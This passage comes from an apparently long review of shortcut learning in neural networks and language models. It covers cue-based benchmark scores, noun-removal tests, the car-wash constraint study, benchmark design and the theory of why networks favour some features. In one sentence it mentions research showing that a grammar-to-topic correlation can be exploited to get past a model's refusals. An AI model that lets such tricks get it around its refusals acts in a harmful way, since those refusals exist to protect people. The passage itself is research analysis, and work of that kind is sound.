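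The researchers then added a second version of every item, with the claim negated so that the other warrant is correct. In the Google example, the new claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly. A model that uses only the warrants picks the same one both times, so it gets one of the two items wrong. BERT's accuracy in its best run fell from 77% to 53%, and its average across runs was 50%, the same as guessing.

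Niven and Kao conclude that cues account for BERT's entire score and that the model learned nothing about arguments. Their mirrored test supports this well, but their other argument is weaker because it adds up gains from the best of 20 runs in separate experiments. The well-known cue "not" pointed to the right answer in only 52% of the test items where it applied, so BERT must have combined it with other cues.

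### Eight large models without nouns

BERT had to be trained on each task, while a large language model can usually follow an instruction instead, but the old shortcuts persisted. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents*, a 2025 paper on simulated learners, cites 2024 work by Yuan and colleagues that found large models using word overlap, negation and writing style as cues.

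In November 2026, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis) ran a broader test, removing whole classes of words from the sentences and measuring how well models still performed. People find many of the resulting items difficult or impossible to label. The paper compared MNLI with ANLI, a collection for which people deliberately wrote hypotheses that fooled strong models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced ANLI, reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on it.

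The measure is the percentage of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on the intact items, s_pert is accuracy on the altered ones, and c is the accuracy of guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8% on intact MNLI items and 73.3% without nouns, so its R is 100 × (73.3 − 33.3) / (90.8 − 33.3), or about 70. On the first of ANLI's three rounds, removing nouns lowered its accuracy from 74.0% to 42.5%, for an R of 23.

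Removing words also makes models favour one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items. Where possible, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest. The correction raised DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22 to 49. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not return the scores it requires, so their figures may be too low.

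The table shows R without nouns for all eight large models. Its last two columns are for new items written for the study.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items in MNLI's style | New items without known cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
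| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |

Models that answer directly retained 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI. The 72% came from RoBERTa, an older model that the researchers trained on MNLI for comparison. The highest figure for a large model was 70%. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the difference in their size had little effect on the results.

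### Shortcuts or memorisation?

A large model might still do well on MNLI with the nouns removed because it saw the test items during training and recognises them. This is plausible, since MNLI is old and widely copied. But if it were the main reason, removing words should lower accuracy less on items in the training data than on other items.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of OLMo 2, a predecessor of the OLMo models they tested. It contained 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's, although the models did much better on MNLI. Using the four models they could run themselves, they then made 80 comparisons between items with and without a matching premise. Only seven showed a clear difference, with models doing better on the matched items in some and worse in others. The search could miss paraphrased copies, and OLMo 2's training text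 is only a rough guide to what Qwen or Muse Glimmer were trained on.

Another common test for memorisation is to hide a word and ask the model to restore it. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used this test and a similar one with hidden answer options on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On average, the six models they tested showed signs of having memorised 72.5% of the questions. That figure is doubtful, because a model can often work out a missing word from the rest of the question. On sentence pairs, Qwen3.8-27B restored 43–70% of hidden words, but only 23–35% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item. Reddy and Karmakar also report that DeepSeek-R1 answered just 29% of the intact questions correctly, close to guessing, which suggests a fault in how they collected the answers.

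The most direct evidence comes from 368 new sentence pairs. Their premises are sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026, so none of the models could have memorised the pairs. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the models tested, wrote most of the hypotheses. For 168 pairs they followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and for 148 they had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs combine old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences. Volunteers labelled every pair without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose labels matched that answer.

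All eight models kept more of their performance on the new items in MNLI's style than on the other new items, as the table shows. This is what we would expect if cues explained their results on MNLI. If memorisation did, they should have lost their robustness on all the new items. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not" and "never", the pattern reversed in all seven models tested this way. They retained 42–59% on the MNLI-style items and 62–74% on the others. So the advantage on MNLI-style items depended on the small words that carry the cues.

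This is good evidence that cues matter, but they may not explain most of the difference between MNLI and ANLI. For the OLMo models, that difference is more than 50 points, while the two kinds of new item differ by less than 20. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two kinds differ by only 4 points. The hypotheses without cues were also longer, and most of the new pairs had only one human label.

Models can also do well on damaged test items because they already know the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions with supporting passages. A simple classifier could not predict the answers from the questions' wording. Yet the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance when the passages were removed, most likely because they already knew the facts.

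Removing nouns, like withholding the image from a chat model, does not show what a model relies on when it has the whole input. All eight large models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact new items without cues. Unlike BERT on HANS, they could evidently draw these inferences without a shortcut.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, did not fit the main pattern. It retained nearly the same share on MNLI (43%) as on ANLI (38%). But the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task, so chance alone could shift an accuracy by about five points either way, enough to move the 43% by more than ten points. Its scores are also not corrected for favouring one answer. On the new items, it did show the usual advantage for MNLI's style, 50% against 42%. These results are too limited to show whether reasoning removes the shortcut or just makes it harder to detect.

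*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models link the grammatical form of a sentence to its subject area, and that people can exploit this link to get around a model's refusals. It did not test reasoning models. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on the data thought to contain the correlation.

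### Examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a shortcut without further training. This can happen during in-context learning, when the model infers a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. For example, if all the positive film reviews in a prompt happen to mention the director, the model might treat any mention of the director as a sign of praise.

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of that time used shortcuts of this kind, and that larger models used them more. This may be because a model that is better at learning from its prompt is also better at learning the accidental patterns in it.

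But examples do not always have this effect. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave the OLMo models five solved examples with the nouns removed, to see whether they would learn to exploit the remaining words. The models did not do consistently better with these examples than with five intact ones. Ordinary training on sentences without nouns did teach RoBERTa to use the remaining words, raising its accuracy on MNLI without nouns from 72.8% to 77.7%.

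Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, on pictures of birds to study how in-context learning goes wrong. Each input was a series of labelled pictures followed by one to classify as a landbird or a waterbird. The background, land or water, usually matched the bird.

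At first the networks ignored the examples and memorised the task. Their worst-group accuracy, meaning their accuracy on the combination of bird and background where they did worst, was no better with 512 examples than with two. The researchers then scrambled the order of the input numbers differently in each series, so that a network had to learn from the examples. The networks did, but their accuracy was still about five points lower on the worst group than on pictures with the usual background.

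The networks used the background because the last picture in each series followed the same pattern as the examples, so the background helped classify it. When the researchers instead chose the last pictures so that the background did not help classify them, the networks learned to discount it. This training helped most when the researchers made the background cue artificially strong. However, the networks could discount shortcuts in unfamiliar tasks only after training on many different tasks. It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models, which learn from far more varied data.

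### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, but the owner needs to bring the car to wash it.

A model that answers "drive" may have understood this, or it may just favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated the two with 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In one version of each scenario, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes the constraint, for example by turning a couch into a lamp that a person can carry. The researchers measured selectivity:

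S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often a model chooses the option the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that option when the constraint is removed. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the constraint scores 0, even if it always recommends driving.

The table gives the results for ten models as of July 2026. The last column covers 16 scenarios like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination.

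| Model | p_A | p_R | S | p_A when an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
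| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

All ten models acted on an absent constraint more often than they overlooked a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never overlooked a real constraint but acted on an absent one 18% of the time, so it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of trick questions. Human raters had a selectivity of 0.87, but this figure is inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters agreed.

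Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 got fewer than half of the car-wash type of question right, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right, and two other models got 96%. These results are more mixed than their statement that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem". Some of the success may come from training on discussions of the viral question. The results do not cover the stronger models released since July 2026.

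The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" in GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and five Qwen models (Qwen3-4B, 8B, 14B and 32B, and Qwen3.5-27B). The preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did for a trip to buy coffee, and the need for the car only made driving somewhat more likely throughout. If a model had treated that need as decisive, it should have preferred driving at every distance.

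Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away, although the car has to be there to be washed. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, but it only weakly preferred walking even when the trip was for coffee 10 metres away, so its correct answer does not show that the need to bring the car decided the choice. This method measures probabilities before the model writes anything, so it provides little evidence about models that reason before answering.

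A broader set of 500 prompts added GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.2, for a total of 17 models. The models again did worst on car-wash questions, averaging 61.5% accuracy, compared with 82–93% on questions with other kinds of constraint. Accuracy rose as the misleading cue weakened. Nobody has traced the preference for walking to particular training data, so calling it a learned shortcut is an inference from behaviour.

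Asking models to think more carefully did little to improve selectivity. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved it, by 0.04. When its notes mentioned the original constraint, the model used to grade the answers marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in scenarios where that constraint no longer applied.

### Needless searches

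Agents are language models that can use tools such as web search, and they can learn shortcuts in deciding when to use those tools. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a needless search doesn't reduce it as long as the answer is right.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested whether an agent would learn a planted cue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and let it search the web or run Python code. In one version, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, while the mathematics problems had none. The tag contained no information about whether a search was necessary.

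When the researchers then put the tag on school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Before training, the tag had almost no effect. On harder mathematics problems, the tag raised the trained agent's search rate from 2.7% to 22.6%. Accuracy barely changed on either set of problems, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the shortcut.

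An instruction to put the final answer between two tags had a similar effect, and it also lowered accuracy on the school problems from 93.4% to 81.6%. The effect depended on how reliable the cue had been in training. At a correlation of 80%, the instruction still raised the search rate on the harder problems by 11.7 points, but at 70% the effect disappeared.

Programming tags, such as the first line of a Python script, had little effect when the researchers attached them to mathematics problems in training. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent improved at factual questions but not at mathematics, so it had no successful use of Python to associate with the tag. When they swapped the tags to check this, search tags on mathematics problems did not lead to needless use of Python, and programming tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. A tag apparently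 causes needless tool use only if it suits the tool and the agent has learned to use that tool well.

If so, more capable agents might be more prone to this shortcut. But the evidence comes from one small model, trained once for 30 steps in each condition, and only one of the two tasks was learnable in that time. Testing the idea would require a stronger agent that masters both tools, with several training runs for each cue.

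## How can a test tell a shortcut from the intended solution?

A test can separate two decision rules only if it contains inputs on which they give different answers. If two rules disagree on a fraction d of inputs from the training distribution, their expected accuracies on an i.i.d. test differ by at most d. In the stars-and-moons images, location and outline always agreed, so d was zero and more images of that kind could not have separated the two rules. In most real data the cues sometimes disagree, but too rarely to affect average accuracy much.

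This is why Geirhos and colleagues want out-of-distribution tests that have a clear shift from the training data, have a well-defined right answer and are hard for current models. The shift need not be visible to people, since a classifier trained to tell the old data from the new can reveal it. White noise would not work as a test for a network trained on photographs, because it has no right answer. Because a test must be hard for current models, tests must change as models improve. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of common-sense language questions, was meant to leave no room for shortcuts, but after language models began to do suspiciously well on it, it turned out to contain more shortcut opportunities than its designers had foreseen.

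A test can meet all three conditions and still miss a shortcut. Suppose someone blurs photographs of cows on grass until most networks struggle. The shift is clear and the right answer is still "cow", but a network that looks for green ground can do well without recognising the cows.

### What each benchmark changes

The missing condition is that the shift must break the link between shortcut and label. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, offer a simple way to state it. Let y be the label and a some other attribute, such as the background. Then

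p(y) = Σₐ p(y | a) p(a)

A shift may change p(a), how common each background is, or p(y | a), how well the background predicts the label. Only a change in p(y | a) breaks the link between background and label. The table sorts well-known benchmarks by which of these they change.

| What changes | Examples | Does the link break? |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | ImageNet-C | No |
| Place or source | Camelyon17, Terra Incognita, PACS | Only for cues peculiar to the old sources |
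| Mix of label and shortcut | Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments | Yes, for the shortcut that the designers chose |
| The input itself | Cue-conflict images, swapped backgrounds | Yes, for the cue that the experimenters edited |

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, to ordinary test photographs. A corruption may remove a fragile cue like fine texture and so expose a network that depends on it. But every object keeps its usual background, so a high score is no evidence against a background shortcut.

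Camelyon17, part of the WILDS collection of benchmarks for shifts that happen in practice, tests whether models can detect tumours in tissue slides from hospitals that supplied no training data. Changing hospitals can break a correlation that depends on one laboratory's stain, but it leaves the correlation between collapsed lungs and chest tubes intact. Ye and colleagues relay a warning from X-ray research that models exploiting spurious cues can still look accurate on external test sets.

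Edited inputs give the most direct evidence because the experimenter chooses which cue conflicts with the label. HANS uses newly written sentences to create this conflict between word overlap and the label. ImageNet-A instead collects natural photographs that several strong models consistently get wrong, but these errors alone don't show which cue, if any, misled the models.

A good score under one kind of shift is weak evidence of a good score under another. In *OoD Bench*, Ye (2022) measured two kinds of shift in existing datasets and found that training methods that were strong on one had limitations on the other.

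### A classifier that never looks at the bird

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They placed photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The table shows the four groups in the training set and how a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background would do on each.

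| Group | Training images | Accuracy of the background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |

This classifier would be right on (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0% of new pictures with the same mix, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Real networks can come close to the imaginary one. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, a ResNet-50 scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. When they trained until the network fitted every training image, it scored 97.3% and 60.0%. The averages differ by less than four points, so someone comparing only those would not guess that the second network had learned far more about birds than the first.

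The same measure works wherever somebody has labelled the shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut is gender. In MNLI, the shortcut is a negation word. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups combine the label with the demographic identity that the comment mentions. The table gives results for ordinary training. The CivilComments results are for BERT and come from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026).

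| Dataset | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 images | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MNLI | 1,521 entailments with negation, of 206,175 pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | not given | 92.6% | 59.0% |

A low worst-group score doesn't prove that a model uses the shortcut. The fully trained ResNet-50 had fitted all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, so part of its 40% error rate on new ones may be overfitting to a small sample. A high score is evidence only against reliance on the shortcut that defines the groups, and the model can still rely on a cue that nobody labelled.

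### Accuracy on the line

Most o.o.d. benchmarks have no such groups and report one average. Researchers usually compare it with the i.i.d. score, and across many models the two turn out to be closely related. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for satellite images and for pictures from wildlife cameras, among others. The relation is roughly

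Φ⁻¹(o.o.d. accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(i.i.d. accuracy) + b

where a and b are the same for all models on a given benchmark. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches differences near 0% and 100% so that the points fall on a straight line.

A model that beats its rivals on new data may therefore just be better all round. Effective robustness removes this advantage:

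effective robustness = o.o.d. accuracy − the o.o.d. accuracy that the line predicts from i.i.d. accuracy

Suppose ordinary models with an i.i.d. accuracy of 80% usually score 65% on the shifted data. A model with the same i.i.d. accuracy that scores 70% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of five points. A model that scores 90% on i.i.d. data and 77% on the shifted data has no effective robustness if ordinary models with 90% i.i.d. accuracy usually score 77% there too.

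Relying on a shortcut raises i.i.d. accuracy but lowers o.o.d. accuracy once the link between the shortcut and the label breaks. If models differed mainly in how much they relied on a shortcut, the line relating their i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy would slope downwards. Many researchers have taken its upward slope to mean that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice. Results on training methods seemed to support this view. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets with several sources each, and found that carefully run ordinary training matched the methods designed for shifts between sources.

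### Benchmarks that reward the shortcut

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) blame the benchmarks instead. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line, so by this argument a good score on them is weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts. Salaudeen's related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes a useful shift as one that reverses or sufficiently weakens the non-causal correlation.

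An o.o.d. test can still favour a shortcut if its data don't differ enough from the training data. Suppose a rule based on the core feature is right 85% of the time everywhere, and a shortcut rule is right 95% of the time in the training data. If the shortcut rule is still right 90% of the time at a new hospital, it is more accurate on both sets of data, and anyone choosing models by o.o.d. accuracy will choose it. The o.o.d. test favours the core feature only if the shortcut rule's accuracy drops below 85%.

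Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, advises researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and to be wary of averaging results over several datasets. The paper itself suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations in the world.

However, the slope of the line is only indirect evidence, and experiments with planted shortcuts show that it can mislead. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, then weakened this link in the o.o.d. test. They also gave some training digits the wrong label and trained networks until they reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. I.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy still rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, o.o.d.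 accuracy fell as i.i.d. accuracy rose.

The same pattern appeared in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images with a planted link between region and label. The line sloped downwards only for networks that had memorised wrong labels. It sloped upwards for networks trained on clean labels, and less steeply upwards for those that had not fully fitted the noisy ones. Sanyal and colleagues explain the downward slope by arguing that memorising a wrong label requires features irrelevant to the task, and that a shift disturbs these features. In their linear model, an answer is more likely to flip when the classifier gives weight to more of these features.

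The results with clean labels count against treating an upward line as proof that a benchmark leaves the link between shortcut and label unchanged. The experimenters had changed that link, and the line still sloped upwards. Perhaps they had not weakened the link enough to meet Salaudeen's condition. It seems safer to measure directly how well the shortcut predicts the label in the test data.

Even when models with higher i.i.d. accuracy also have higher o.o.d. accuracy across a whole benchmark, the reverse can be true on a subset of its examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per benchmark and recorded which o.o.d. examples each model got right. They then searched for subsets of examples on which models with higher i.i.d. accuracy did worse. The table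 shows the largest subset on which the correlation between i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy was about −0.3 or lower.

| Benchmark | All o.o.d. examples | Largest subset with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS (objects, four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
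| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS (tested on sketches) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 77%. A hospital that picked the model with the best i.i.d. score would tend to get one that does worse for most of these patients.

A search for patterns may find one by luck, so the researchers chose the subsets with one set of models and checked them with others. Random subsets still showed a positive correlation, and the examples that models most often misclassified showed almost none. The search does not identify the cue responsible. The selected X-rays differed only modestly from the full set in their findings, with 68% labeled for unusual conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% in the full set. Wrong labels in the test data could produce a similar pattern,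 since a better model's predictions would match them less often, but they are unlikely to account for three quarters of a dataset.

Some researchers doubt that better benchmarks would change the results. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) reports that techniques meant to isolate causal features did not improve out-of-distribution accuracy on the many datasets it covers, and leaves it to their proponents to find real datasets where they do. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The shortcut may keep working under many ordinary shifts, and a model that ignores it loses useful information. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the shift a user expects, and a benchmark can help with that decision only if it includes that shift.

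The same weakness affects uncertainty methods, which researchers often rank on corrupted images and other shifts of this kind.

### Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

Testing with worst-group accuracy or edited inputs requires first identifying a possible shortcut. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system for text classifiers, searches for possible shortcuts automatically and then checks whether a model uses them.

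The system first shows a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asks it for surface patterns. Each pattern comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for whether the hypothesis contains a negation. The system runs the code on the examples and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, if the association also holds on a second portion of the data.

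So far this shows only that the data contain a shortcut opportunity. To find out whether a trained classifier takes it, a language model makes a small edit that removes the pattern from a text without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The quantity of interest is

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

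where "label" is the one that the pattern suggests. If removing the pattern makes the classifier clearly less inclined to give that label, on average over many texts, the system counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

In MNLI, UNMASK identified ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had found by hand. BERT used nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. A strong correlation in the data is thus a poor guide to what a model has learned, and two models trained on the same dataset can use different patterns.

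As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the system on two collections of film reviews. It found words that predicted whether a review was favourable, but removing them while keeping the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions. This is what we would expect if the model responds to the sentiment rather than particular words, though the result comes from a single training run.

The edits are UNMASK's weak point. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 preserved the right answer. The other six could lower the average probability by as much as six points even in a model without shortcuts, and the threshold for counting a pattern as used was only three points, so small effects are somewhat suspect. When a text contained several patterns, the system usually removed them together, so Δp may overstate the effect of each. UNMASK also cannot find a shortcut that can't be written as a line of code, such as a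 topic or a writing style.

### Four versions of an easy question

A simpler check is to ask a model variations of the same question. If it understands the question, it should also answer a version with different names, a different order or a different picture. This check doesn't require naming a shortcut or having access to the training data. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied it to 18 recent models, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in the same family require the same reasoning but don't always have the same answer.

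Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that four attempts at each of the four questions, drawn from those six, are all correct:

family score = Πⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here cⱼ is the number of correct attempts at question j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. One wrong attempt among the 24 lowers a family's score from 1 to 5/15, or one third.

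GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and had an average family score of 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6% and 80.5% on the same two measures, and the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% and 18.6%. The questions are harder for models than ordinary easy questions because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of the models they used for selection got wrong.

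A model that relies on familiar wording should show this kind of inconsistency, and 8% of wrong answers fit that description because the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. But 73% were perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned the causes. A second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

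The pattern of failures within families is also hard to interpret. If a model lacked the underlying ability, it should fail several members of a family together. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was only three points above the 77.4% expected if its failures were independent. But different models often failed the same version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong attempts, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. The scores alone don't show whether something in that version misled the models or made the question harder. An experimenter would have to vary its details one at a time to find out.

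A model can also get a perfect family score by using a shortcut, because a cue that remains in all four versions will lead to the right answer every time.

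## Why do networks prefer some features to others that predict better?

UNMASK's results for BERT showed that a network can ignore a feature that strongly predicts the label, so something else must also affect which features it uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input, regardless of how well it predicts the label.

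To avoid a circular definition of "easy", Hermann and colleagues build data in which they set both properties before training.

### Two features, one amplified

Each example in their data has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Both numbers follow bell curves with a variance of 1, centred above zero when y is +1 and equally far below zero when y is −1. Predictivity is the probability that the sign of the number matches the label:

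ρ = P(sign(z) = y)

Centres at ±1.28 give the core feature a predictivity of 0.9, and centres at ±1.04 give the shortcut 0.85. The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. In a typical experiment α_s/α_c is 64, so the shortcut varies 64 times as much in the input as the core feature does, although it says less about the label. A linear rule could still recover both numbers exactly.

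Some use of the shortcut is sensible, because two imperfect features together predict slightly better than one. The two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With these settings, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. The researchers therefore measured how far a network departs from that classifier:

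reliance = |mean of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |mean of ŷ · sign(z_c)|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Here ŷ is the classifier's prediction, +1 or −1, and the means cover 900 test inputs spread evenly over the combinations of z_s and z_c. Reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature.

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, it preferred the shortcut even when the shortcut predicted less well. One example network in the paper had a bias of 0.53.

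The bias grew as the researchers added layers, with shortcut predictivity set at 0.85 and the ratio at 64. Networks with linear units showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) was enough to produce it.

The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each picture and used the colour of each shape as one of the two features. A ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, favoured the larger shape. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if its colour was the worse predictor. This may partly explain why networks use backgrounds, which often cover more of a photograph than the object does.

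To test that idea, the researchers trained networks on Waterbirds pictures in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all made the networks rely more on the bird. None of these changes affected how well the background predicted the label, so the results are good evidence that availability matters in more natural pictures too.

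### What the kernel argument proves

Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why linear and ReLU networks differ. It starts from the known result that the internal features of very wide networks barely change during training. Training such a network is therefore close to kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The network's architecture determines the measure of similarity, which is called the neural tangent kernel.

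The researchers next break the kernel into eigenfunctions, the basic patterns from which the trained network builds its predictions. They then rescale one feature slightly and calculate how much the predictions change. If rescaling the shortcut changes the predictions more than rescaling the core feature does, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut.

In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network, the difference between them has the same sign as

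α_s² μ_s² − α_c² μ_c²

where μ is the distance of a feature's class centres from zero. If two features predict equally well, the network is therefore more sensitive to the amplified one. Taken at face value, the formula also says that a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 beats a core feature with 0.9 once the amplification ratio exceeds 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24.

The proof assumes a two-layer network of unlimited width, replaces the ReLU network's true measure of similarity with a quadratic curve, and places the examples of each class very close to their centre. That closeness makes both features almost perfect predictors, so it is questionable to apply the formula to features that are right 85% or 90% of the time. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, which gives the direction of the difference but not the size of the bias in practice. The paper calls shortcut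 bias "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures", but the evidence for tanh units and deeper networks is experimental.

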